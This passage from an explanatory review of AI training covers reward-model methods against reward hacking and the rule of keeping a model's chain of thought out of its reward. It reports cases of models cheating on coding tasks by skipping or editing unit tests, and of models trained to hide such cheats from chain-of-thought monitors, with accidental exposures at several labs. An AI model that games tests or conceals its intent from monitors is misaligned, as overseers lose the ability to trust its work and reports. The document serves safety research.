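$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s - m)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (s - m)}$$

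Here *m* is the mean of the old answers' representations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The new regulariser, IBL, subtracts γ*D*<sub>M</sub> from each answer's reward, where γ sets the penalty's strength. The usual KL penalty keeps the model close to its old probabilities for each token, whereas IBL lets the wording change freely as long as the answer stays near the old answers in the compressed space.

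The detection statistic, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), is the share of new answers that lie unusually far from the mean of the old answers. If the old answers follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. A new answer counts as an outlier if that probability is below a threshold such as 1%. In 128 dimensions, a typical old answer would lie about 11 units from the mean, and the test would flag anything beyond about 13. The researchers filter the old answers to make them more nearly Gaussian and also transform the representations, so MOP is better read as an index than as an exact probability.

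They tested both additions on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. InfoRM beat the ordinary reward model on all four. On helpfulness prompts, it won 40.5% to 75.5% of comparisons and lost at most 20.1%.

InfoRM did less well on harmlessness. Without IBL, it lost more comparisons than it won against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty on two of the four models. It lost 37.8% and won 29.7% on Qwen 2.5, and lost 27.3% and won 25.1% on Llama 3. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on these prompts. With IBL added, InfoRM won 42.1% and lost 18.8% on Llama 3. For harmlessness at least, the bottleneck therefore did not replace a penalty on drifting from the original model.

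IBL's design also means that it penalises every unfamiliar answer, even one that is unfamiliar because it is better than anything the model wrote before.

### Removing a feature by name

A bottleneck discards features that nobody has listed. Other methods begin with a suspect. For length, Chen and colleagues gave a reward model two outputs, or *heads*, which compute scores from the same internal summary. During training the sum of the two scores has to predict people's choices, and an extra loss pushes length into one head and out of the other:

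$$\mathcal{L} = \big|\rho(r^{Q}, L)\big| - \rho(r^{L}, L)$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, *L* is an answer's length, *r*<sup>L</sup> is the length head's score and *r*<sup>Q</sup> is the quality head's. A further loss keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal. The developer then discards the length head and uses only *r*<sup>Q</sup> in reinforcement learning.

Developers can instead keep the ordinary reward and subtract a penalty for each token. Chen and colleagues found that this helped, but less than ODIN did. *IR³* (2026) offers a more general version of the same choice. It splits a reward into a clean part and a hacking part, and a developer can either optimise the clean part alone or also penalise the hacking part.

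ODIN's quality head had a correlation of −0.03 with answer length, and its overall accuracy on human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a study with eight college students as raters, people preferred answers from models trained with ODIN to equally long answers from models trained with the ordinary reward and a length penalty.

Another approach changes the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

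Ideally, this method would compare each answer with a *counterfactual*, an answer identical except for the feature in question. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it is hard to shorten a response from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else. The paper therefore adds a training penalty that makes the score statistically independent of the feature. Independence is necessary but not sufficient for the score to stay the same whenever only that feature changes.

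Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, combined a bottleneck with a separate place for information excluded from the score. Their CausalRM splits the internal summary into a "causal" part, which alone determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. A second head is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. A decoder has to reconstruct the full summary from both parts, which keeps the encoder from throwing information away.

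In the mathematics test, the average score CausalRM gave barely varied with answer length. The other reward models gave shorter answers higher scores, the reverse of the usual bias, so a fixed penalty on length would have made their bias worse.

### Removing what has nothing to do with the prompt

Some features of an answer earn reward regardless of the prompt. One can write the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* as *r*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*y*) + *v*(*x*, *y*), where *u* is what the answer earns under any prompt and *v* depends on how well it fits this one. A bonus for bullet points would be part of *u*.

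*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to shrink *u*. The developer takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so training penalizes a reward model that still scores the one with bullet points higher. Bullet points can still earn a reward when the content is relevant.

The method needs care with safety data. Working instructions for making a poison are dangerous under any prompt, so the reason to mark them down belongs partly in *u*. If those instructions and a harmless recipe were both attached to a question about tax and labeled a tie, the reward model would learn to ignore the difference between them. A developer could avoid this by leaving such pairs out, but would first have to find them.

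### Rewriting answers into one style

A developer could also convert every answer into the same style before the reward model reads it. Researchers have used this kind of rewriting mainly to test reward models. For *RM-Bench* (2024), GPT-4o produced three versions of each answer: a detailed one with Markdown formatting (such as headings and bold text), the same text without the formatting, and a short summary. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that on the hard part of the benchmark, the correct answer is always in a plainer style than the wrong one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly used a language model to paraphrase every response and checked whether the reward models' preferences stayed the same.

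Using the rewriter as a filter during training would raise problems that a one-off test does not. The rewriter might correct an error or drop a caveat, and the reward model would then score an answer the language model didn't give. Stripping Markdown is fairly safe, but RM-Bench made its short versions by summarising, which removes detail along with length. The language model could also drift into badly organised text without losing any reward, because the reward model would see only the rewritten version.

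### Shortcuts that predict the labels

InfoRM argues that people care about detail, not mere length. But its training objective doesn't include that distinction, because it rewards the encoder only for predicting people's choices. If length predicts those choices, length counts as relevant information.

Results on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can ignore style, suggest that this is a real limit. The bottleneck raised accuracy on RM-Bench by only 0.4 to 1.2 points across the four models in the 2025 experiments, compared with 1.2 to 3.8 points on the more general RewardBench. If discarding style were the main benefit of a bottleneck, one would expect larger gains on RM-Bench.

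Yang and colleagues added a shortcut to the training data. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to both kinds of answer equally often. The ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, InfoRM lost 4.0 and CausalRM lost 1.7.

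This result is better than expected from the objective, because such a reliable cue should pass through either bottleneck. The reason is unclear, but the result shows that a bottleneck can weaken a shortcut without eliminating it.

The same researchers' mathematics experiment had a more worrying result. Before reinforcement learning, their language model answered 66.9% of questions correctly on two standard tests. Training against InfoRM reduced that to 48.0%, while the ordinary reward model left it at 67.8% and CausalRM raised it to 74.0%. The scores InfoRM gave kept rising as the answers got worse, which it was designed to prevent.

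Yang and colleagues were testing a rival method, and InfoRM might have done better with different settings. But a developer would have had little warning, because InfoRM's accuracy on held-out pairs from the same tests was 66.1%, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%.

### Removed features can come back

Long answers tend to have more headings, examples and paragraphs, so a reward model that cannot use length directly can still estimate it from these features.

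ODIN's quality head still chose the longer answer more often than people did, even though its score had almost no correlation with length. In the test data, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The quality head agreed with them on 82.4% of those pairs and on 45.4% of the pairs in which they preferred the shorter answer. It therefore chose the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model.

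Both can be true because ODIN measures correlation across answers to many prompts, whereas each choice is between two answers to the same prompt. Some of the remaining preference for longer answers may be legitimate, if longer answers in this data were better in ways the quality head could detect. But on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head still agreed with them less than half the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model.

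Methods that rewrite answers have a related problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* warns that changing one attribute of an answer can unintentionally change others correlated with it, which is one reason it uses tied pairs. CausalRM's second head doesn't solve this either, because it removes information about people's choices from the non-causal part but doesn't stop the causal part from containing a proxy for length.

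### When length and formatting are part of the quality

People often like lists because they are easier to read. Of the five features Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, reward models and people agreed most on list formatting. Training against it raised their disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3%. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection, because these reward models had not been favouring either feature more than people did.

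ODIN's accuracy also fell, from 86.8% to 82.4%, on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. This fits the theoretical argument that a manipulable feature should usually get less weight rather than none.

The right style can also depend on the request. *RMGAP* (2026) used a language model to write prompts that each favour one of four styles without naming it. For example, someone who mentions having a minute before a meeting probably wants a short answer. A reward model that cannot detect length will not reliably prefer the short answer, and one that always prefers brevity will choose wrongly when a request calls for a longer answer.

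### Rare evidence of harm

A bottleneck might also discard information that seldom affects the choices in the training data, even if that information matters for safety. The objective allows a rough estimate of when this would happen.

If a warning sign appears in a fraction *q* of answers, a standard result in information theory implies that flagging it adds a penalty of at least about β ln(1/*q*) each time. If the sign settles a comparison that would otherwise be a coin flip, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, the penalty exceeds the gain once the sign appears in fewer than about one answer in 1,000. With β at 0.01, the threshold falls below one in 10<sup>30</sup>, so rarity alone would never justify discarding the sign.

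The value of β that worked best on harmlessness prompts is thus also the most likely to discard rare evidence. Real warning signs seldom occur alone, and an encoder may be able to transmit several of them with little information, as a single sign of danger. But keeping evidence that never affected a choice in the data doesn't help predict those choices, so the objective favours discarding it at any β above zero. An ordinary reward model may not use such evidence in its score either, but training doesn't push the evidence out of its internal summary, where a separate monitor might still find it.

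The published tests don't show a general loss of accuracy on safety. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, InfoRM was right on 60.1% of pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset outside its training data, compared with 57.8% for the ordinary reward model. But an average like this would hardly change if a reward model missed one unusual kind of harm, even a serious one.

InfoRM's outlier detection has the same blind spot. It works in the compressed space, so it can't flag an answer that differs from ordinary ones only in features that the compression discarded.

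### A list that an auditor can read

A learned bottleneck does not produce a list of what it removed. Its output is a set of noisy, unlabeled numbers, and retraining on new data may change what they represent. An auditor can write pairs of answers that differ in one feature and check whether the scores change, but this only tests features the auditor thinks of.

An explicit input rule, such as "strip all Markdown before scoring", is easier to check because an auditor can compare the text before and after. Several methods fall between these two.

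| Method | What selects the features to remove | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Training, from people's choices | Scores on test pairs |
| CausalRM | Training, from people's choices | Scores on test pairs |
| ODIN | The designer, who names length | The score's correlation with length |
| Rewritten training pairs | The designer, who names each feature | The added pairs, and scores on test pairs |
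| Rewriting before scoring | A written instruction | The exact text that the reward model receives |

*SteerRM* (2026) presents a method meant to make removal inside the network more specific. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, and compares answers that have the same content with and without Markdown. It then suppresses the features that respond to the formatting, without retraining. An auditor could at least get a list of the suppressed features, though each might also carry information other than formatting.

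*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) defines the features it targets by simple counts that anyone can verify, such as the number of characters, exclamation marks or bold markers in an answer. Vagueness and flattery can't be counted this way. *One Bias After Another* measured similarity to a particular model's style, which probably no one would have thought to target in advance.

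Yang and colleagues note that methods which require a named feature depend on designers anticipating what a language model will exploit, and this is the main argument for a learned bottleneck. A developer could combine the two, using an explicit rule for features that are easy to name and remove and a bottleneck for the rest. The rule would let the developer say firmly what the reward model cannot read, but not what it can infer from the remaining text.

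## Keeping a model's reasoning out of its reward

The best-known explicit rule about reward inputs in AI training is that the reward may depend on a model's answer or actions but never on its chain of thought. The rule excludes a whole text rather than a feature such as length, and its purpose is to keep the reasoning usable as evidence. Whether the ban needs to be complete depends partly on how much reward pressure it takes to make the reasoning unreliable as evidence. OpenAI has tested heavy pressure directly, and accidents at three companies have since provided some evidence about other cases.

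### What the rule forbids

The chain of thought still changes during training under this rule. Suppose a model receives a prompt *x*, writes reasoning *z* and then gives an answer *y*. Basic reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + R\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Here *R* is the reward for the attempt, π gives the model's probabilities, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity grows fastest. The term with *z* alone makes the reasoning from a high-scoring attempt more likely to recur, and the other term does the same for the answer. The rule restricts only what *R* can depend on. If *R* depends only on *x* and *y*, two chains of thought that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, no matter how frank each is. If the reward code also reads *z*, training can favour one of them for its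 wording.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) explains why unscored reasoning might stay readable. Language models first learn from human text, so the reasoning that helps them most will probably be in human language too, including reasoning about how to cheat. If a model writes that a task looks hard and that it will try skipping some tests, it is then more likely to skip them than to write a proper solution. When the cheat earns a reward, training reinforces both the cheating and the openly written plan, so the model behaves worse but a monitor can read the plan.

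OpenAI recommended at the time that developers of the most advanced reasoning models avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought, and use even light pressure only with extreme caution. That December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model's tests, to clarify that it had still not trained on the chain of thought. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi gives a broader rule that developers should train only on the final output, and never on any technique for finding out what the model is up to.

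### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI monitored a reasoning model, the company's most advanced at the time, while it trained. Its task was to add features to existing software so that all the *unit tests*, short programs that each check one piece of code, would pass. They used GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer, as the monitor and prompted it to look for signs that the model had got around the tests without doing the work.

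The model found two cheats that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Both left recognisable text in the code, so a simple search could find them and show what the monitor had missed. The researchers compared a monitor given only actions and outputs with one also given the reasoning.

| What the monitor saw | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both cheats | Precision |
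|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Recall is the share of cheats that the monitor flagged, so access to the reasoning cut the false negative rate from 40% to 5%. The early exit accounts for most of the improvement. Precision is the share of flags that the text search confirmed. It understates the accuracy of both monitors' flags, because the monitors checked for every kind of cheating and the search detected only two.

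The monitor that could read the model's reasoning also caught rarer cheats that worked only on particular problems. The model sometimes wrote placeholder code where the tests were weak, or read the expected results out of the test files. In some environments it recovered the reference solution from compiled files that the developers had forgotten to delete. OpenAI's staff could then repair the environments while training continued, and the two widespread cheats almost disappeared soon afterward.

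These recall figures come from cheats that are easy to identify in hindsight. Baker and colleagues hadn't found many cheats that the monitor missed, but they acknowledged there could be others nobody had noticed.

### Putting the monitor into the reward

If reasoning reveals cheating so well, a developer might hope to stop the cheating by penalising reasoning that shows it. To test this, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. They made cheating easy by letting the model edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This measure misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers straight into the code, but editing the tests was the easiest cheat to learn.

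In this experiment the monitor read only the model's reasoning. When the reward depended on the tests alone, cheating rose steadily, and halfway through training the monitor was catching almost all of it. The monitor hadn't changed, but it caught a larger share because the model more often stated its plan openly when it cheated.

The researchers then changed the reward so that an attempt had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The model trained this way wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the model trained on the original reward. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero.

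Both changes fit the new reward, under which an announced cheat earns nothing but a silent one earns as much as a genuine solution.

OpenAI published an example from each model. The model trained without the penalty wrote that it could skip all the tests, then skipped them. The model trained with the penalty discussed at length whether a counter should increase at the start of a new build, briefly mentioned adapting the test, and then replaced the test's only check with a line that does nothing.

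Anyone who read that edit would notice the problem, so only a monitor that can't see the actions would miss a cheat this simple. Baker and colleagues thought that more complex cheats might be hard to carry out without explicit reasoning, but expected this to become easier as models improve. The experiment shows that training can remove the evidence of cheating from a chain of thought, but not that a monitor with access to everything would fail equally badly.

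Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished attempts, without affecting training. For each task, they sampled attempts until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the model trained with the penalty produced more genuine solutions than the filtered model and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalized model's rate of accepted cheats began to climb quickly, while the filtered model's stayed low.

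By the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts by the model without the penalty, so the filter left it with no answer to return. However, a developer can see this kind of failure, unlike silent cheating.

A developer with a reliable measure of cheating could penalise the reasoning, stop before the model began to hide its intent, and keep the early gain. Baker and colleagues could find that point only because they had designed the tasks to make cheating detectable. Developers rarely have such a measure in real training environments.

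### Judges that score only the answer

OpenAI had hidden reasoning from a judge before this experiment. Its *deliberative alignment* method, from December 2024, teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. During reinforcement learning, a judge model used the rules to score the answers, without access to the reasoning. The researchers withheld the reasoning to avoid encouraging deception in it.

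The method still shapes the model's reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, by training the model to imitate examples whose reasoning refers to the rules. Baker and colleagues later said this stage could introduce reasoning that is harder to monitor, which the reward might then reinforce, but they considered its actual effect unclear.

In OpenAI's work on *confessions*, from December 2025, the model answers and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. A judge scores that account only for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting to a cheat. Unlike a chain of thought under the usual rule, a confession is scored, so it is only as trustworthy as the judge. If the judge can't tell that the model cheated, a false report of good conduct may score as well as a true one.

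### When the reward saw the reasoning by accident

Keeping a model's reasoning out of its reward depends on software that withholds the reasoning from the reward code. A large training run combines many environments, often from different teams, and any of them can pass the reasoning to that code by mistake.

In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model's reasoning had been exposed in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reasoning reached a reward model, which could have rewarded or penalised any aspect of it.

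Anthropic does not know how much this error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. On one test of whether a model can pursue a hidden task unnoticed, the success rate among attempts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. A second test showed no consistent change. A more capable model might do better on such tests even without the error, so these results can't show how much of the change the error caused.

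Redwood Research lists two earlier cases. One was another technical error, which exposed reasoning during the training of Claude Opus 4.6. It affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but these came near the end of training, where they may have had more influence on the finished model. In the other case, Claude Opus 4's reasoning reached the systems that scored the model, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

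Such a mistake could also affect later models, because Anthropic begins training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models in this chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

In 2026, OpenAI built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and ran it on past training runs. It found that graders, the language models that scored attempts, had been able to read the reasoning in part of the training of several GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI investigated and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses that finding.

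OpenAI first compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts. OpenAI's general monitorability score also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training, and a repeat of GPT-5.4 Instant's training gave the same result. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, without causing substantial changes. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model.

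Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. But it pointed out that the grader comparison couldn't detect small effects. If two blind graders with different prompts disagree in 3% of cases, a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed.

Redwood described how a model could learn to stop mentioning power-seeking goals while its general monitorability score stayed the same. In its example, the model mentions such goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking this would be 15 episodes per million, although the review misplaces a decimal point and gives 150. Redwood argued that even so few penalized episodes might amount to more training than in almost any published research on how quickly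 monitorability declines. The corrected figure is a tenth as large, which weakens that comparison but doesn't necessarily make it wrong.

Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed this kind of statement. Even if it did, Redwood expected the reasoning to reveal most actual attempts to do harm, so the main loss would be evidence about a model's goals before it acts on them. Redwood also noted that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable results.

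The clearest sign of damage from an accident appears in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

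If those solution features track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, far less than the use of hacking terms fell. The model may have begun to describe its hacks more briefly or in milder words, in which case a search for particular words would have exaggerated the drop in mentioned hacks.

In a comparable run after Google had removed the reward's access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Training in general is therefore much less likely to have caused the decline, although one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

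### Why the findings differ

| Case | Exposure | How the reward used the reasoning | What the developer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Every episode | No reward if a monitor flagged it | Recall on a known cheat | Fell to nearly zero |
| Google | One small run | Penalty for shortcuts | Share of hacks not mentioned | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of episodes | Graders could read it | Grader agreement, general monitorability score | No clear change |
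| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | Reward code could read it | No comparison that isolates the effect | Unknown |

The amount of pressure depends on how much the reasoning affects the reward, as well as on the share of episodes exposed. Redwood's rough estimate is that if differences in reasoning cause a fraction *s* of the spread in rewards, training on *N* episodes should change the reasoning about as much as training on *sN* episodes in which the reasoning determined the whole reward. With *s* at 0.0001, a million episodes would have about the same effect as 100 of those episodes. The estimate assumes a simplified form of reinforcement learning, but Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it.

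In Baker and colleagues' experiment, *s* was large because the monitor's verdict on the reasoning could cancel the reward for an otherwise successful attempt. OpenAI's grader comparison puts an upper limit on *s*, but the company keeps the scale of its training confidential, so outsiders don't know *N*. Outsiders know the share of Anthropic's episodes that were affected, but not the total number of episodes or *s*. An 8% exposure could therefore have had a smaller effect than a 1.5% exposure, or a much larger one.

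What the reward penalises also matters. Baker and colleagues penalised the same statements that the monitor was looking for. A grader that reads the reasoning while judging an answer's helpfulness might instead favour a confident tone, which could leave admissions of cheating intact. OpenAI's experiments on confidence are therefore only weak evidence about how quickly a model would stop mentioning bad intentions.

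The measurements differ in the same way. Google counted hacks that the model didn't mention, so it could directly detect a change in disclosure. A general monitorability score covers many kinds of behaviour and might not change when one rare kind of statement disappears. OpenAI's result and Google's are therefore compatible.

### Checking that the barrier works

The simplest check is to read exactly what the reward function receives. Redwood estimates that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error, if the auditor knew that the reasoning shouldn't be there. If 8% of episodes contain exposed reasoning, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance is about 78%. At 0.01%, the upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6, it is 1%, and an auditor would need about 30,000 samples to reach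 95%.

Errors of this kind tend to affect whole environments, so a developer could improve the odds of catching them by checking a few samples from every environment, even those rarely used in training. Redwood also suggests giving extra attention to especially influential stages, such as the end of training.

Another check is to change only the reasoning and see whether the reward moves. The tester keeps the prompt *x* and answer *y*, replaces the reasoning *z* with *z′*, and computes

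$$\Delta = R(x, y, z') - R(x, y, z)$$

If the barrier works, Δ is zero. Some graders score the same episode slightly differently each time, so the tester also has to score the unchanged episode repeatedly and check whether Δ is larger than that variation. For an agent, the actions and tool results must stay the same too. A computer can run this test on far more episodes than a person could read.

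If *z′* is just another ordinary chain of thought, the test might never trigger a penalty for admitting to a cheat, so the tester should also insert such admissions and other statements that a monitor would need to see. Even then, the test shows only whether the grader reacts to the statements tried. Inspecting the grader's inputs can reveal that it receives the reasoning even if the reasoning doesn't currently affect its scores. This matters because a change to the grader's prompt could make the reasoning start to affect them.

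Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the error in the Claude 4.6 models with a few hours of one person's work. It thinks building a process to catch most faulty environments before training might have taken a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, but they suggest that verification takes little effort compared with training a frontier model.

Neither test covers reasoning that a model writes in its answer, which the reward is supposed to depend on. Nor does either test cover pressure from the developers' own decisions. If developers fix only the environment flaws that a chain-of-thought monitor reveals, training will keep rewarding the model for exploiting other flaws without mentioning them in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues described this pressure as very small and had found no evidence of it in practice.

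Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping its monitors and audits out of the process of developing fixes. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple test that recreates it and use that test to develop a remedy. They then train on data from a third source. Anthropic deliberately made one exception to this separation during Mythos Preview's training, when filters with access to the reasoning screened some of the transcripts that the model learned to imitate.

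### The case for some pressure

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, penalizing reasoning that revealed cheating reduced cheating, and early in training there was no measured increase in cheating that the reasoning didn't reveal. A complete ban on using reasoning in the reward gives up this benefit. Whether the ban is still worthwhile depends partly on what developers do with a monitor's reports.

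If a model cheats in a fraction *c* of attempts and a monitor has recall *r*, the share of attempts with an unnoticed cheat is *c*(1 − *r*). In a hypothetical case where the model cheats in 60% of attempts and the monitor has 95% recall, that share is 3%. If a penalty on the reasoning halves the cheating but reduces recall to zero, the share rises to 30%. But if nobody acts on the monitor's flags, the developer is choosing between 60% cheating and 30%, and the penalty looks better.

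OpenAI staff used the flags to repair training environments, so they still made use of the reasoning while keeping it out of the reward. Repairing an environment also removes the reward for a cheat even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, which a penalty on reasoning can't do.

An older safety argument also favours scoring reasoning. *Process supervision* gives a model feedback on its intermediate steps, whereas outcome supervision judges only the result. A model trained on results alone can learn to reach correct answers through bad reasoning, and the research organisation Ought described process supervision as "safety by construction". Baker and colleagues argue that their findings complicate this view, because rewarding reasoning that people approve of can also teach a model to hide reasoning they wouldn't approve of. They suggest that developers might supervise only part of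 the chain of thought. The disclosure rewards that Fu, Li and colleagues tested are another possible compromise.

The rule also has commercial drawbacks. Raw reasoning can contain material that a company wouldn't show its users, such as details of a dangerous chemical that the model considers before refusing a request. Long chains of thought are also expensive, but penalising their length could lead the model to do some of its reasoning outside the text. Baker and colleagues use the term *monitorability tax* for what developers give up by avoiding such pressures. Developers can avoid part of this tax by having a separate model summarise the reasoning for users, as OpenAI recommends.

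No published result shows that very slight pressure on reasoning is harmful. The better argument for a complete ban is that developers can't yet tell when pressure becomes harmful, but they can check whether the reward code receives the reasoning at all. Redwood nevertheless warns against focusing too much on this one rule. It thinks that training on earlier models' outputs, and pressure on answers that spreads to the reasoning, could plausibly have reduced monitorability more than OpenAI's accident did.

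## How pressure on the answer still reaches the hidden reasoning

Training can make a model's reasoning less frank even if the reward code never receives that reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) penalised a small model for mentioning certain things in its answers, and the model stopped mentioning them in its reasoning too. They named this effect *feedback spillover*, meaning that training pressure on a model's output also changes its unscored reasoning. A follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2026), describes two causes and a remedy for each.

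### Two routes through the gradient

Suppose the reward has two parts, both computed from the answer *y* alone. The task reward *T* is for getting the problem right, and the penalty *P* is for something the developer doesn't want to see in the answer. With *z* again standing for the reasoning, replacing *R* in the basic reinforcement learning gradient with *T* − *P* gives four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,&T\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) \;-\; P\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)\\ +\;&T\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z) \;-\; P\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)\,\big]\end{aligned}$$

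*P* doesn't depend on *z*, but in the second term it multiplies the gradient of the reasoning's probability. If frank reasoning tends to come before penalised answers, training makes frank reasoning rarer. This is called *conditional* spillover because the model's answer is conditioned on the reasoning before it.

For example, take a model that always gets the right answer, worth 1 point, by using a hint in the prompt. It loses half a point if its answer mentions the hint. Suppose its answer mentions the hint 80% of the time when its reasoning does, and 20% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. The model then averages 0.6 points when its reasoning mentions the hint and 0.9 when it doesn't, so training favours leaving the hint out of the reasoning. This pressure lasts only while the answer is more likely to mention the hint when the reasoning does. Once the model leaves the hint out of every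 answer, it gets 1 point either way.

The fourth term is supposed to change only the answers, but the same weights produce the reasoning. A training step of size η along this term changes the log-probability of some other piece of reasoning, *z′*, by roughly

$$-\,\eta\,P\;\nabla\log\pi(z'\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

The dot product is positive if weight changes that make the penalised answer more likely also make *z′* more likely. This is plausible when both contain the same phrase, and training then suppresses the phrase in both places through *parametric* spillover.

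### A remedy for each route

*Reward targeting* trains the reasoning on *T* alone, while still training the answer on *T* − *P*. In the example, frank and silent reasoning would both receive a reward of 1.

The *mind and face* technique uses one model, the mind, to write the reasoning and another, the face, to write the answer. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed the idea under the name "Shoggoth+Face". Because the two models share no weights, penalizing the face's answer can't directly change the mind's reasoning.

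| Term | Effect | Reward targeting | Mind and face |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)$ | Reinforces reasoning that leads to correct answers | Keeps it | Keeps it, for the mind |
| $-P\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)$ | Discourages reasoning that leads to penalised answers | Removes it | Keeps it, for the mind |
| $T\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)$ | Reinforces correct answers | Keeps it | Confines it to the face |
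| $-P\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)$ | Discourages penalised answers | Keeps it | Confines it to the face |

Each remedy therefore leaves the other route open. With both in place, the mind's weights φ and the face's weights ψ follow separate gradients:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[T\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(z\mid x)\big], \qquad \nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\big[(T-P)\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

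Reward targeting only works if the developer can separate the task reward (*T*) from the penalty (*P*), which isn't possible when a reward model gives one combined score for an answer's correctness, tone and harmlessness. It also has a drawback when the penalty is for a harmful action, such as deleting a colleague's files, rather than for mentioning something. The mind, which writes the hidden reasoning, would then get no training signal against planning the deletion, and the developer would be relying on the face, which writes the answer, not to carry it out.

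### Three environments

Drori and colleagues trained Qwen models in three environments and averaged the results over ten runs. They applied the same check to the answer and the reasoning, but only the answer's result counted towards the reward. A high training reward with a low detection rate in the reasoning indicates spillover.

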